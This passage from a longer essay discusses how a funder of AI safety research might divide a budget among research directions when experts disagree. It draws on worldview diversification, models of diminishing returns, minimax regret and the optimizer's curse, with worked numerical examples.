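Ngo considers several objections. If two delegates disagree about whether to turn left or right, and both think it matters enormously, any decision will seem terrible to one of them. He thinks real choices usually offer more room for compromise. Advice is also harder to score than predictions, because an expert may give advice about a dozen fields to someone who enters only one. Delegates might make threats, and to bargain well they need to understand one another well, which is the work the funder was trying to avoid.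 Ngo answers that people find bargaining intuitive, and that simple negotiations in good faith over a handful of decisions would be enough.

Shah eventually restated Ngo's view as a rule for a funder: choose a panel of experts, weight them, and spend on each expert's favoured policies in proportion to the weights. He found this reasonable, but thought the size of the weights still mattered just as much. Cutting an expert's weight from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the funder's resources. Ngo replied that with millions of possible actions, delegates can concede on the many they care little about in return for the few they care about, so a change in one delegate's weight should make little difference to the others. Shah answered that every delegate wants money, and the others can't spend what one delegate receives.

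For a funder with a fixed amount to grant, Shah's argument is stronger. Ngo's reply fits decisions such as how to run a training programme, where delegates care about different things. Dividing a grant budget makes Garfinkel's question about how much weight to give Yudkowsky more pressing. When the funder in the example dropped Expert 3, the averaged budget did not change, but $33.3 million moved out of A in the divided budget.

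Shah and Ngo also disagreed about what a funder should base the weights on. Shah rated three signs of how much good an expert's advice would do, scoring them out of ten for usefulness as a guide and ease of checking. He gave the results of an expert's past recommendations seven for usefulness but only one for ease of checking. The accuracy of the expert's beliefs got three for usefulness and five for ease of checking. He gave the coherence of the expert's worldview only two for usefulness, noting that many popular science books are coherent and wrong. Ngo gave it five because he thought the biggest successes often come from strong, coherent views. These scores are rough guesses, but they show why even people who accept Ngo's argument often fall back on forecasting records.

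### Treating an expert as a black box

One commenter on *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* thought Ngo was going in the wrong direction altogether. The commenter argued that a funder that averages credences treats each expert as a black box that outputs probabilities, and that a funder that follows recommendations examines even less of the expert's reasoning. The commenter would rather extract the claims behind each expert's view. Most worldviews contain a few strong claims about how the world works and little about anything else, so two of them usually conflict in only a few places.

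The commenter's example was again Yudkowsky, who may have no firm view about X, Y or Z separately but thinks no combination of them will solve alignment. The commenter found this single claim more useful than a list of his predictions or proposals. Ngo replied that other researchers, such as Paul Christiano, think some combination will work. Anyone who tries to build a new worldview from extracted claims will soon run into that contradiction, but the policies Yudkowsky and Christiano recommend might be almost entirely compatible.

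The commenter saw nothing wrong with the contradiction. In their view, if two general rules have each held up across many situations but give opposite answers about alignment, one of them must fail there, and someone who doesn't know which should say so and look for the reason. Ngo agreed, but pointed out that people sometimes have to act before they find the reason. By the end, the commenter suspected that the two mostly agreed.

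A funder can often do what the commenter wants. Suppose two experts put the debate laboratory's chance of success at 48% and 12%. The programme officer asks why, and learns that both expect a 60% chance of success if human judges can follow the debates, and none if they can't. They disagree only about whether judges can follow the debates, which one expert thinks is 80% likely and the other 20%. She could average those two probabilities to 50%, which gives the laboratory a 30% chance of success. She could also pay for an experiment with human judges before she commits the full $2 million. She would not have thought of the experiment if she had just averaged 48% and 12%, or given each expert half the money.

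This works only when experts can say what their conclusions depend on and the funder can follow the explanation. Ngo's proposal is for the remaining cases, when the funder has run out of time or the experts' reasons are incompatible.

### Worldview diversification at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving has divided money between worldviews for about a decade. It calls the practice worldview diversification and applies it mainly to large allocations between cause areas, such as global health and farm animal welfare.

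Open Philanthropy, as the foundation was then called, explained the practice in 2016 by comparing people and hens. It cited an estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100, and roughly estimated that campaigns against cages could produce the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. By these estimates, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of hen life matters as much as a year of human life, but no good if hens do not suffer in a way that matters.

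In 2016, the foundation relied mainly on the claims that several worldviews were highly plausible and that spending on each would have strongly diminishing returns. It tended to think their expected values were roughly similar. It also suggested that there might be no common scale for comparing them, but was unsure what to make of that possibility.

It also offered an argument about fairness. Imagine people with different values making a deal before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will give some to each person's most important cause, until returns diminish. The rich person would achieve perhaps half as much for their own cause, and everyone else would gain far more than they would without the deal.

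Coefficient Giving's current explanation, *Worldview Diversification*, starts with the lack of a common scale for comparing what people value. It describes four worldviews, concerned with global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. People who hold them may disagree about what kind of thing matters, as well as how much. For example, one person may count animal and human suffering equally, while another thinks this misses what is distinctively bad about human suffering, and more research would not settle their disagreement.

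The foundation therefore generally sets each worldview's share of the budget by how credible it finds that worldview overall, though it has no precise formula. It admits that this approach won't do the most good by any single standard, and that the philosophical claim behind it is controversial. It thinks concentrating on one area can make sense for smaller donors or those with more conviction.

### Does the argument apply to research directions?

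Coefficient Giving's main argument does not carry over well to AI safety research. An interpretability researcher and a control researcher usually both want to avoid a catastrophe but disagree about which work will help. A funder can therefore compare their proposals by how much each would reduce the probability of catastrophe. Nobody can measure that reduction well, but it is still a common scale. *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* notes that the standard account of how to decide under uncertainty about facts is expected utility theory, under which one picks the option with the highest expected value.

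The fairness argument doesn't apply here either. The people in the imagined deal need protection because they want different things. Researchers who all want to avoid the same catastrophe should be content for the money to go wherever it would do the most good, even if their own direction gets none. In practice they may object, because they also need salaries.

On a common scale, the funder has to consider both how credible an expert is and how much difference the money would make if that expert is right. Suppose it trusts two experts equally. A pessimist thinks $100 million would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points if spent on agent foundations and not at all if spent on control. An optimist thinks the same money would do nothing in agent foundations but would reduce the chance by one percentage point if spent on control. The average reductions are 0.01 points for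 agent foundations and 0.5 for control, so a funder that averages beliefs pays for control.

If the funder gave each expert half the money, again assuming no diminishing returns, it would expect a reduction of about 0.26 points, roughly half as much. If the pessimist is right, the funder would lose only 0.02 points by giving her no money, whereas if the optimist is right, it would lose half a point by giving the pessimist half.

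The same arithmetic can favour someone who exaggerates. Suppose a third expert says that his project alone would cut the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. The other two think it would achieve nothing, and the funder gives him only 2% of the weight. His project then averages 1.2 points, more than twice as good as control, and gets the whole $100 million. If the funder gives him 0.5% of the weight instead, the project averages 0.3 points and gets nothing. Few funders could confidently say whether someone like this deserves 2% or 0.5%. If the funder divided the budget by weight, he would get $2 million at the higher weight and $500,000 at the lower.

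Ngo warns of this danger when he says that one worldview with extravagant estimates could determine every decision. *The train to crazy town* draws a similar contrast for moral theories and other broad worldviews, and suggests that committing everything to the option with the highest expected value may suit ideal agents but is too risky for everyone else. The worry applies to disputes about facts too, because a common scale doesn't protect a funder from bad estimates. A funder can reduce the danger by giving less weight to people whose claims go beyond their evidence, but it has to judge how much less.

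Some disputes in AI safety are also partly about values. A researcher who cares most about preventing deaths in the next twenty years might rank projects differently from one who cares most about humanity's distant future. The funder can ask whether two experts would still disagree about which projects to fund if they agreed on all the facts. If so, Coefficient Giving's argument for shares has some force. Otherwise, the funder has less reason to treat the disagreement as a clash between worldviews it can't compare.

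Shah gave a more practical reason for dividing a budget, which applies even when everyone agrees on the goal. Ideally, he thought, people would compare every possible action and take the one with the highest expected impact. That takes too long, so they consider only the actions that more experienced people have thought of. If those are also too hard to evaluate, they can divide their resources among the experts according to how much good they expect each expert's recommendations to do, provided there is enough money for diminishing returns to matter. If that is too hard to estimate, they can weight the experts by something easier to check, such as their forecasting records.

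Shah sees dividing the budget as a shortcut for a funder that can't do the full comparison. A funder need not use it for every grant. It might average experts' beliefs about control and interpretability, where researchers can say what result they expect and what it would be worth. In agent foundations, a researcher may be unable to say how many percentage points a theorem would contribute, and the funder may be unable to work it out for her. The funder could instead set aside a few million dollars for her to spend on the work she thinks best.

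## When does spreading money do more good than backing the best guess?

The funder in the running example has credences of 50% in A, 30% in B and 20% in C. Whether they should spread the money or back A alone depends mostly on how much good the second $50 million does in a direction compared with the first.

### The comparison with investing

People who want to spread safety funding often compare it to investing. A field that bets everything on its favourite approach has nothing if that approach fails, just like an investor who puts everything into one company. Krakovna (2017) wrote in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that AI safety is "too important to put all the eggs in one basket".

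Critics of the comparison reply that investors have a reason to spread their money that a safety funder lacks. Losing all their savings would hurt investors more than doubling them would help, so they accept a lower average return to make heavy losses less likely. *Worldview Diversification* (2016), by Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky, says that a foundation that does no good faces no special consequence comparable to bankruptcy. It can therefore risk achieving nothing if the chance of doing a great deal of good is large enough.

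The critics' case is even stronger when the aim is to prevent a single catastrophe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%. One set of grants is certain to cut it to 9%. Another has an even chance of cutting it to 8% or leaving it at 10%. The overall chance of catastrophe is 9% either way, so even a risk-averse funder has no reason to prefer the first set.

Philosophers disagree about risk in charitable giving more generally. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that wanting to avoid risk can be a good reason to divide one's gifts. The dispute matters to a funder that cares about the degree of harm, such as how many people a disaster kills, but not to one that cares only whether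 the disaster happens.

Supporters of spreading also argue that safety may require several things at once, such as a method that works and a way to notice when it fails. This argument doesn't depend on variance. Suppose two lines of work are both necessary, and the good they do is proportional to the product of the amounts spent on each. Then splitting $100 million equally gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 units of good, splitting it into $80 million and $20 million gives 1,600, and spending it all on one gives nothing.

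That is a good reason to pay for both, but it doesn't apply to the running example, where only one direction is useful and the funder doesn't know which. In that example, spreading money helps only if smaller grants do more good per dollar.

### Solving the running example

With constant returns, every dollar spent in the useful direction does as much good as the one before. If $100 million spent there does 1 unit of good, giving everything to A has an expected value of 0.50. Dividing the money in proportion to the credences gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38, which is 24% less. Spreading does less good because each dollar moved from A to B has a 30% chance of being useful instead of a 50% chance.

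With logarithmic returns, every doubling of the money adds the same amount of good, so going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. If a, b and c are the amounts given to the three directions, in millions of dollars, the funder wants the largest possible value of

0.5 ln a + 0.3 ln b + 0.2 ln c, where a + b + c = 100.

The slope of ln a is 1/a, so another million for A adds about 0.5/a to the total. Another million for B adds about 0.3/b, and another million for C about 0.2/c. If one of these is larger than another, the funder gains by moving money towards it. It has nothing left to gain when

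0.5/a = 0.3/b = 0.2/c.

The three amounts must therefore be in the ratio 50:30:20. Since they add up to $100 million, A gets $50 million, B $30 million and C $20 million. So with logarithmic returns, the funder should divide its money in proportion to its credences.

The best split is different for other curves. Suppose x million dollars in the useful direction does an amount of good equal to x^(1−k)/(1−k), where k measures how quickly returns diminish and k = 1 is the logarithm. An extra dollar then does good in proportion to x^(−k), so by the same reasoning, each direction's best share is proportional to its credence raised to the power 1/k.

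| k | What doubling the money does | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doubles the good | $100M | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | Multiplies the good by 1.41 | $65.8M | $23.7M | $10.5M |
| 0.7 | Multiplies the good by 1.23 | $57.1M | $27.5M | $15.4M |
| 1 | Adds the same amount each time | $50M | $30M | $20M |
| 2 | Halves the distance to a ceiling | $41.5M | $32.2M | $26.3M |

The row for 0.7 comes from Karnofsky's guess that, at the sums that mattered to Open Philanthropy, giving ten times as much to causes such as AI risk would accomplish only about twice as much.

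He illustrates this with ten options, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. If $1 million does one unit of good in an ordinary option, it does five units in the best one. Putting all $10 million into the best option does ten units of good, while putting $1 million into each option does 5 + 9 = 14 units. Under the formula, the best split puts a little over half the money into the best option and does about 15.7 units.

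### How large the budget is compared with the direction

The logarithm makes the first few dollars in a direction almost infinitely valuable, so every direction with any credence gets some money. Replacing ln x with ln(1 + x/s) removes this problem, where s is the amount of funding at which the next dollar does half as much good as the first. The best division of $100 million then depends on s.

| The next dollar is half as good after | A | B | C |
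|---|---|---|---|
| $10M | $55M | $29M | $16M |
| $50M | $75M | $25M | $0 |
| $150M | $100M | $0 | $0 |

A smaller budget should go to fewer directions. If s is $50 million, the first $33 million should all go to A, because until then the next dollar does more good in A than in B.

*The one charity theorem* gives an informal proof that a donor with a very small sum does the most good by giving it all to the charity that does the most good per dollar. A small gift barely changes how much good the next dollar does, so each charity's good per dollar stays roughly fixed, and splitting the gift would move money to charities that do less with it. This holds even when the donor is uncertain how much good each charity does per dollar, because the donor can use the best estimate for each.

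The proof fails if the gift is large enough to change the figures, or if a charity needs a known amount to reach some goal. *Philanthropic diversification* credits a similar 1997 argument to Steven Landsburg, and also makes an exception for very large gifts and very small charities. A donor with $10,000 can usually pick one direction, but a funder with $100 million should often split the money among several.

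The level of funding at which returns fall off also changes as a field grows. In 2016 Karnofsky thought tens of millions of dollars a year could probably pay for the best opportunities in a cause such as AI risk, and that spending much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. His old foundation spent $351 million in 2025, which suggests its staff now see more worth funding, so a funder shouldn't rely on his figure.

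### Why research might have diminishing returns

The strongest theoretical case for logarithmic returns comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He considers problems where a certain amount of work achieves a complete solution and any less achieves nothing. For questions such as how to write down a concrete description of human values, nobody knows that amount to within a factor of ten. His rough test is that one cannot name any amount X and be more than 30% confident that the work needed lies between X and 10X.

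Suppose the cost is somewhere between a low figure L and a high figure H, and is equally likely to fall within any doubling between them. Then

chance of success after spending z = ln(z/L) / ln(H/L).

If L is $1 million and H is $10 billion, spending $10 million gives a 25% chance of success and spending $100 million gives 50%. Each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points. Although the problem is all or nothing, a funder who doesn't know where the threshold is should expect smoothly diminishing returns.

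If the useful direction in the running example is a problem like this, putting all $100 million into A gives a 25% chance of success (0.5 × 50%). Dividing the money 50/30/20 raises the chance to 39%.

A research direction usually contains many problems, some much harder than others. Suppose ten cost $1 million each, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each. Researchers who start with the easiest will solve ten with the first $10 million, but will need another $100 million for the next ten and $1 billion more for the last ten. Cotton-Barratt shows that this pattern holds only if the difficulties span a wide range and the harder problems are no more valuable on average than the easier ones. It also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

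Returns to research can be roughly logarithmic even when researchers don't know which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt tried a simple model with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and divided effort equally among the unsolved ones. When he raised total effort from 200 units to 1,000, the value of the next unit fell to about a quarter of what it had been, close to the fifth that exactly logarithmic returns would give.

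The historical evidence loosely fits this picture. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's 1978 observation that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially, which is the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. Drug development looks similar. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, before a modest recovery.

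But Cotton-Barratt doubts that a shortage of easy discoveries explains the whole decline in drug development. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grew like the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and like the square root in young ones. Square-root returns correspond to k = 0.5 and a division of about 66/24/11. The number of first-rate contributors is only a rough guide to progress, though.

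None of these figures comes from AI safety. But most research directions in AI safety are young, so Wagner-Döbler's result suggests a somewhat larger share for the favourite than the logarithm does. Karnofsky's guess falls between the two. Without better evidence, a funder whose budget is large enough for returns to diminish could therefore start by giving A between half and two thirds of the money.

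### Why research might have increasing returns

Each extra dollar spent on one approach can also do more good than the last. A lone researcher in a new direction may achieve little, because there is nobody to check the work or build on it. A half-finished method may protect nobody. For example, a monitoring system that catches sabotage in the laboratory doesn't reduce the risk until a company can run it on its own models. If safety methods help only once they are mature, and getting them to that point is very hard, it may be best to put all the money into the approach most likely to succeed.

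Spreading does much less good than backing the best guess in such cases. Suppose doubling the money in the useful direction does four times as much good. Giving everything to A still has an expected value of 0.50, but the 50/30/20 division has only 0.16.

A fixed threshold can have the same effect. Suppose each direction produces its full value with $60 million and nothing with less. The funder can fully fund only one, so it should choose A. A 50/30/20 split would achieve nothing, whichever direction turned out to be useful.

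With a threshold of $50 million, however, the funder could pay for A and B and have an 80% chance of funding the useful direction. With a threshold of $33 million, it could pay for all three and be certain of funding the useful one. If A needed $120 million, B $60 million and C $40 million, the funder couldn't afford A, its favourite, and should fund B and C.

Many directions probably need some minimum amount and then have diminishing returns. If each direction achieved nothing below $25 million and had square-root returns above it, the best division would be $50 million for A and $25 million each for B and C, with an expected value of 0.60. C's ideal share without the minimum would be only about $11 million, but giving it $25 million is still better than dropping it, because the best division between A and B alone has an expected value of 0.58.

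The threshold argument also requires the funder to know roughly where the threshold is. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption that the cost could be anything from $1 million to $10 billion, the 50/30/20 division was best. If the funder can narrow the range to $30 million to $120 million, putting everything into A is best, with a 43% chance of success compared with 31% for the best split. People who argue that safety methods are all or nothing therefore need to say how much they think finishing one would cost.

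A funder that doesn't know which curve applies can compare how much value each division of the money would lose under the other curves. In the table, 1 is the full value of the useful direction. The logarithmic column gives the chance of success when the cost lies between $1 million and $10 billion.

| A/B/C, in millions | Constant returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns | Nothing below $60M |
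|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 66/24/11 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 50/30/20 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 33/33/33 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0 |

When returns diminish, the three mixed divisions do almost equally well, so the exact shares matter little. Putting everything into A loses 19% of the best possible value with square-root returns and 36% with logarithmic ones. With constant returns, spreading loses between 16% and 33%. The 66/24/11 division is the best or close to the best in every column but the first, though it passes the $60 million threshold only because A happens to get $66 million.

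### Covering assumptions and covering scenarios

Krakovna argues for a portfolio partly because nobody knows how future AI systems will work, so she thinks research teams should start from different assumptions. For example, a team that expects future systems to resemble today's will run experiments on today's systems, while a team that expects something different will do more theory. She thinks a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the reasonable assumptions. She defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial work because it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

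Krakovna argues that a portfolio makes it more likely that at least some researchers will be right. In the running example, funding all three directions raises the chance that the useful one gets some money from 50% to 100%. If the threshold is $33 million or less, that is what the funder should want. If returns are constant, spreading the money gains nothing, because the useful direction is more likely to get money but gets less of it. Her argument therefore works best for the first team to explore an assumption, and is little help in deciding whether to fund a tenth.

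In a 2017 talk, Cotton-Barratt proposed a portfolio based on four scenarios for when very powerful AI might arrive. If it arrives within ten years, there is no time to train new researchers, so only people already in a position to help can do much. If it arrives in 10 to 25 years, there is time to build careers and academic fields. If it takes 25 to 60 years, people can lay foundations carefully. If it takes longer still, he would mostly build broad institutions that help later generations decide for themselves.

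Cotton-Barratt rejected the strategy of doing whatever seems generally useful across all four scenarios, because people who think so vaguely may miss the best opportunities. He also rejected preparing only for the most likely scenario, because people may have much more leverage in another. By leverage he means roughly how much a year of work would change the outcome if a given scenario came about.

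A funder can include leverage in the running example by multiplying each credence by how much good the direction would do if it proved useful. Suppose C, the least likely direction, would do three times as much good as A or B. The products are then 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C. With constant returns, all the money should go to C. With logarithmic returns, the split becomes about $36 million for A, $21 million for B and $43 million for C.

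Cotton-Barratt thinks the highest product of likelihood and leverage isn't enough to decide what to back, because leverage falls as people take the best opportunities. He therefore wants a community to discuss likelihood, leverage and diminishing returns together. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he had already argued that, other things equal, people should favour risks that might come early, partly because more people will work on the later ones.

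Most projects in his portfolio would still be designed for one main scenario. People can specialise while the community spreads its effort, so a funder that wants a varied portfolio doesn't need each grantee to diversify. He adds that a project for one scenario shouldn't do damage in another. Someone who announces that AI is certain to arrive in five years will find it harder to be taken seriously later if it takes 25.

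### How to tell which case applies

A funder can learn a lot about returns by asking a laboratory for three budgets instead of one. Suppose the programme officer asks the debate laboratory what it would do with $500,000, $1.5 million and $2 million. With $500,000, it could design an experiment with human judges but not run it. With $1.5 million it could run the experiment, and with $2 million it could add more judges and get a slightly firmer result. She should give it $1.5 million or nothing, unless the firmer result is worth the extra $500,000. If she split $1.5 million equally among three such laboratories, none of them could run its experiment.

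Returns stay roughly constant when people repeat a known task. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a huge pile of rubbish, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed. Running an existing safety test on more models is similar, as long as there are more models worth testing. Returns are more likely to diminish when a research direction contains many separate questions and researchers can answer the easy ones first, or when the most capable groups already have as much money as they can use.

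The case for spreading money is weaker when a project needs a large, known amount of work. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a project with an unpredictable part and a repetitive part that takes 1,000 units of work. Nobody can finish it with less than 1,000, however lucky they are with the unpredictable part. An AI safety project might be like this if it needs one very large training run. The case is also weaker if nobody could use a partial result. A catalogue of flaws in current models may be useful when half complete, but a procedure for containing a dangerous model may not be.

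The effect of a threshold also depends on whether it applies to one laboratory or to a whole research direction. If a laboratory needs $5 million to do useful work, a donor with $5 million should fund only one. A funder with $100 million can fully fund 20 such laboratories across all three directions. It has a reason to fund each laboratory fully, but a threshold would be a reason to put everything into A only if it applied to the direction as a whole.

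The funder can improve a budget without drawing the whole curve by comparing the weakest grant it plans to make in A with the best proposal it has turned down in B. Suppose each costs $1 million, and the grant in A would do 1 unit of good if A proves useful, while the proposal in B would do 2 units if B does. With credences of 50% in A and 30% in B, the expected values are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the funder should move the million to B. It can repeat the comparison until no move helps. The method fails when a direction needs a large sum before it achieves anything, because the first million in B will look worthless even if spending $60 million there would be worthwhile.

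## Does deep uncertainty justify further hedging?

So far the funder has known its credences, even when it was unsure how quickly returns diminish. Under deep uncertainty, it cannot defend any single set of probabilities. It may have written down 50%, 30% and 20% but be unable to explain why the figures shouldn't be 35%, 35% and 30%. Diminishing returns would justify spreading the money anyway, so the harder case is constant returns. A funder that trusts its credences should then give everything to A, but some economists think a funder that can't defend its credences may have reason to split the money.

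### Minimax regret

In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), the economist Charles Manski imagines an epidemic of x-pox, a disease that everyone in a community will catch and that kills anyone who goes untreated. Doctors have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which, and taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everybody lives or everybody dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, half the community is certain to live. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

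For such choices he uses a rule called minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951. The regret of a budget is how much less good it does than the best budget would have done. The funder works out the largest regret each budget could lead to and picks the budget with the smallest one. To do this, the funder doesn't need probabilities, only upper and lower bounds on what each option could achieve.

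In a simple example with two directions, a dollar in A does between 0 and 10 units of good, and a dollar in B does between 2 and 6. A funder that takes the midpoint of each range as its expected value gets 5 for A and 4 for B, so it gives everything to A. Under minimax regret, it gives A a share a of the budget and considers the two worst mistakes:

1. A turns out to be worth 10 and B only 2. The funder loses 8 units on every dollar it gave to B, so its regret is 8(1 − a) per dollar of the budget.
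2. A turns out to be worth 0 and B 6. It loses 6 units on every dollar it gave to A, so its regret is 6a.

Giving A more money reduces the regret from the first mistake and increases the regret from the second. The largest possible regret is lowest when the two are equal, which happens when 8(1 − a) = 6a. A's share, a, is then 8/14, or about 57%, and the largest regret is 3.4 units per dollar, compared with 6 if everything goes to A and 8 if everything goes to B.

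Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the general formula. If M(A) is the most by which A could beat B, and M(B) is the most by which B could beat A, then

A's share = M(A) / (M(A) + M(B)).

Whenever either direction might be the better one, both numbers are above zero and the rule splits the money. In *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008), Manski makes exceptions for large fixed costs, which resemble the funding thresholds in the previous section, and for moral objections. The usual objection is that similar people should get the same treatment, which matters for patients but hardly for research directions.

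A more cautious rule, maximin, compares only the worst outcomes. A could do nothing and B will do at least 2 units of good, so maximin gives everything to B. Manski prefers minimax regret because it keeps the decision close to the best one whatever turns out to be true. In this example, though, the gap can still be large. If A is worth 0 and B is worth 6, the 57/43 split does only 2.6 units of good per dollar, compared with 6 from giving everything to B.

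### Where the bounds come from

The funder no longer has to defend its probabilities, but it has to defend its bounds.

| Good per dollar in A | Good per dollar in B | Using midpoints | A's share under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 2 to 6 | All to B | 45% |
| 0 to 10 | 2 to 6 | All to A | 57% |
| 2 to 10 | 2 to 6 | All to A | 67% |
| 0 to 20 | 2 to 6 | All to A | 75% |
| 0 to 100 | 2 to 6 | All to A | 94% |

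Raising A's upper bound from 10 to 20 moves about $18 million of a $100 million budget. Few people could say whether agent foundations might achieve at most 10 units or 20, and a researcher who claims 100 gets nearly all the money. Minimax regret therefore gives little protection against people who exaggerate.

The shares also depend on which extremes can occur together. Perhaps A and B both do more good if future AI systems resemble today's, so that A is worth 10 only when B is worth 6, and 0 only when B is worth 2. Then A can beat B by at most 4 and lose to it by at most 2, and A's share rises from 57% to 67%.

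Minimax regret does respond more smoothly to small changes. When A's upper bound falls from 10 to 7, its share drops from 57% to 45%, whereas A loses its whole budget under the midpoint rule. A steadier budget matters to a laboratory that can't easily rebuild a team, but it makes less difference to the good the funder can expect to do, because the midpoint rule switches between directions only where the two look about equally good.

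In the running example, the regret is whatever money goes to the two useless directions, so minimax regret gives each direction a third, even if the funder is 90% confident in A. If someone proposes a fourth direction that almost nobody believes in but nobody can rule out, each of the four gets a quarter. If the funder instead lists A as two separate directions, only one of which can be useful, A's total share rises from a third to a half. A funder using this rule still has to decide which possibilities to take seriously, and that is hard to do without something like a probability.

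An option the funder doesn't choose can also change its decision. Suppose it can pay for only one project. In one scenario A is worth 0 and B is worth 6, and in the other A is worth 10 and B is worth 2. The largest regrets are 6 for A and 8 for B, so the funder picks A. Then a third project, C, appears that is worth 12 in the first scenario and 0 in the second. The largest regrets become 12 for A, 8 for B and 10 for C, so the funder now picks B, even though it has learned nothing new about A or B. A funder that maximised expected value would never switch from A to B for this reason.

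The x-pox example also makes a stronger case for hedging than most decisions about AI safety do, because splitting the treatments is certain to save half the people. Manski himself notes a similar limit with carbon emissions, which affect the whole planet wherever they come from. An AI catastrophe could also affect everyone, so splitting a safety budget between two research directions would change the chance that everyone is safe, rather than guarantee that half the world is.

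### Being risk-averse about doing good

One defender of Coefficient Giving's worldview diversification tried to give the practice a statistical basis. He assumed constant returns and two causes of unknown value. Under those assumptions, a funder that maximises expected value gives everything to the cause with the higher average value. If neither cause can do harm, a funder that minimises its largest possible regret instead divides the money in proportion to each cause's best-case value. He admitted that people more or less have to guess those best-case values.

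He then tried a different justification, supposing that the funder is risk-averse about the total good it does, so that going from 1 unit to 2 counts for more than going from 9 to 10. In each of 1,000 rounds, he drew the values of the two causes from random distributions, worked out the best split for this funder, and compared that split with three simpler rules.

| Rule | How often it was closest to the best split | Average squared distance from the best split |
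|---|---|---|
| All to the cause with the higher average value | Most often | Largest |
| In proportion to each cause's 95th percentile | Second | Second |
| In proportion to each cause's average value | Least often | Smallest |

Dividing the money in proportion to one's best guesses was rarely the closest of the three rules to the ideal budget but never very far from it, and he took that as a case for worldview diversification. But the simulation assumes that the funder is risk-averse, which a critic would dispute. For a funder that cares only about expected results, the all-in rule would be right every time. When he made the funder much less risk-averse, the all-in rule beat the proportional one on average squared distance too. That measure also shows only how far a budget is from the ideal one, not how much good is lost.

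The results also depended on the percentile. When he used the 80th percentile instead of the 95th, the second rule did much better than the other two. He found this troubling, since nothing in the problem determines which percentile to use.

A commenter asked whether it is reasonable to be risk-averse about other people's welfare at all. In the commenter's example, a donor can either take a 60% chance of helping two people, and otherwise help neither, or help one of them for certain, chosen by a fair coin. Each person has a 60% chance of getting help under the first option and 50% under the second, so both would prefer the first, but a sufficiently risk-averse donor would choose the second.

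The author accepted that risk aversion has unpleasant consequences but answered that risk neutrality does too. He cited the St Petersburg paradox, a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a risk-neutral person should pay any price to play, which seems absurd. The commenter pointed out that risk aversion alone doesn't remove the paradox, because the prizes can grow quickly enough to offset the aversion. The author finally said that he was simply risk-averse and treated this as not open to debate.

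The commenter's objection is the stronger argument for someone giving money away. The St Petersburg game shows that expected value gives strange answers when the possible winnings are unlimited, but a funder comparing interpretability with control doesn't face unlimited winnings. Whenever it trades some expected value for a safer result, it faces a choice like the one between a 60% and a 50% chance of help. And if the aim is to prevent one catastrophe, risk aversion about whether it happens gives no reason to spread the money, as the previous section showed.

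Risk aversion can also change which direction gets more money. If the funder values every doubling of the total good equally, Manski's version of minimax regret for that case gives A 44% in the example above, instead of 57%.

### The optimiser's curse

A funder might also want to spread its money because it distrusts its own estimates. It has good reason to distrust them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than they estimated, even if their estimates are right on average. This happens because the top-ranked option is more likely than the others to be one they have overestimated.

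The size of the disappointment depends on how many options there are. When three options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With 30 options, the average is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes. A funder that reads 30 proposals and picks the most impressive should therefore expect much more disappointment than one that reads three.

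The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options, after a reader found a mistake in the original simulation.

| Gap between true values, in typical errors | Average disappointment, in typical errors | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
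| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgement about how good such options usually are, before comparing them. In the simplest case, where true values and errors both follow bell curves, the funder moves each estimate towards the average:

revised estimate = average + w × (estimate − average), where w = (spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (typical error)²].

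In the two-direction example, the midpoints were 5 for A and 4 for B. Suppose the average research direction does 3 units of good per dollar, and true values typically differ from that average by 1. The funder's typical error is 2 for A, which is speculative, and 1 for B. Then w is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, and the revised estimates are 3.4 for A and 3.5 for B. The correction puts B slightly ahead, so with constant returns the funder should give everything to B instead of A, and still has no reason to split the money.

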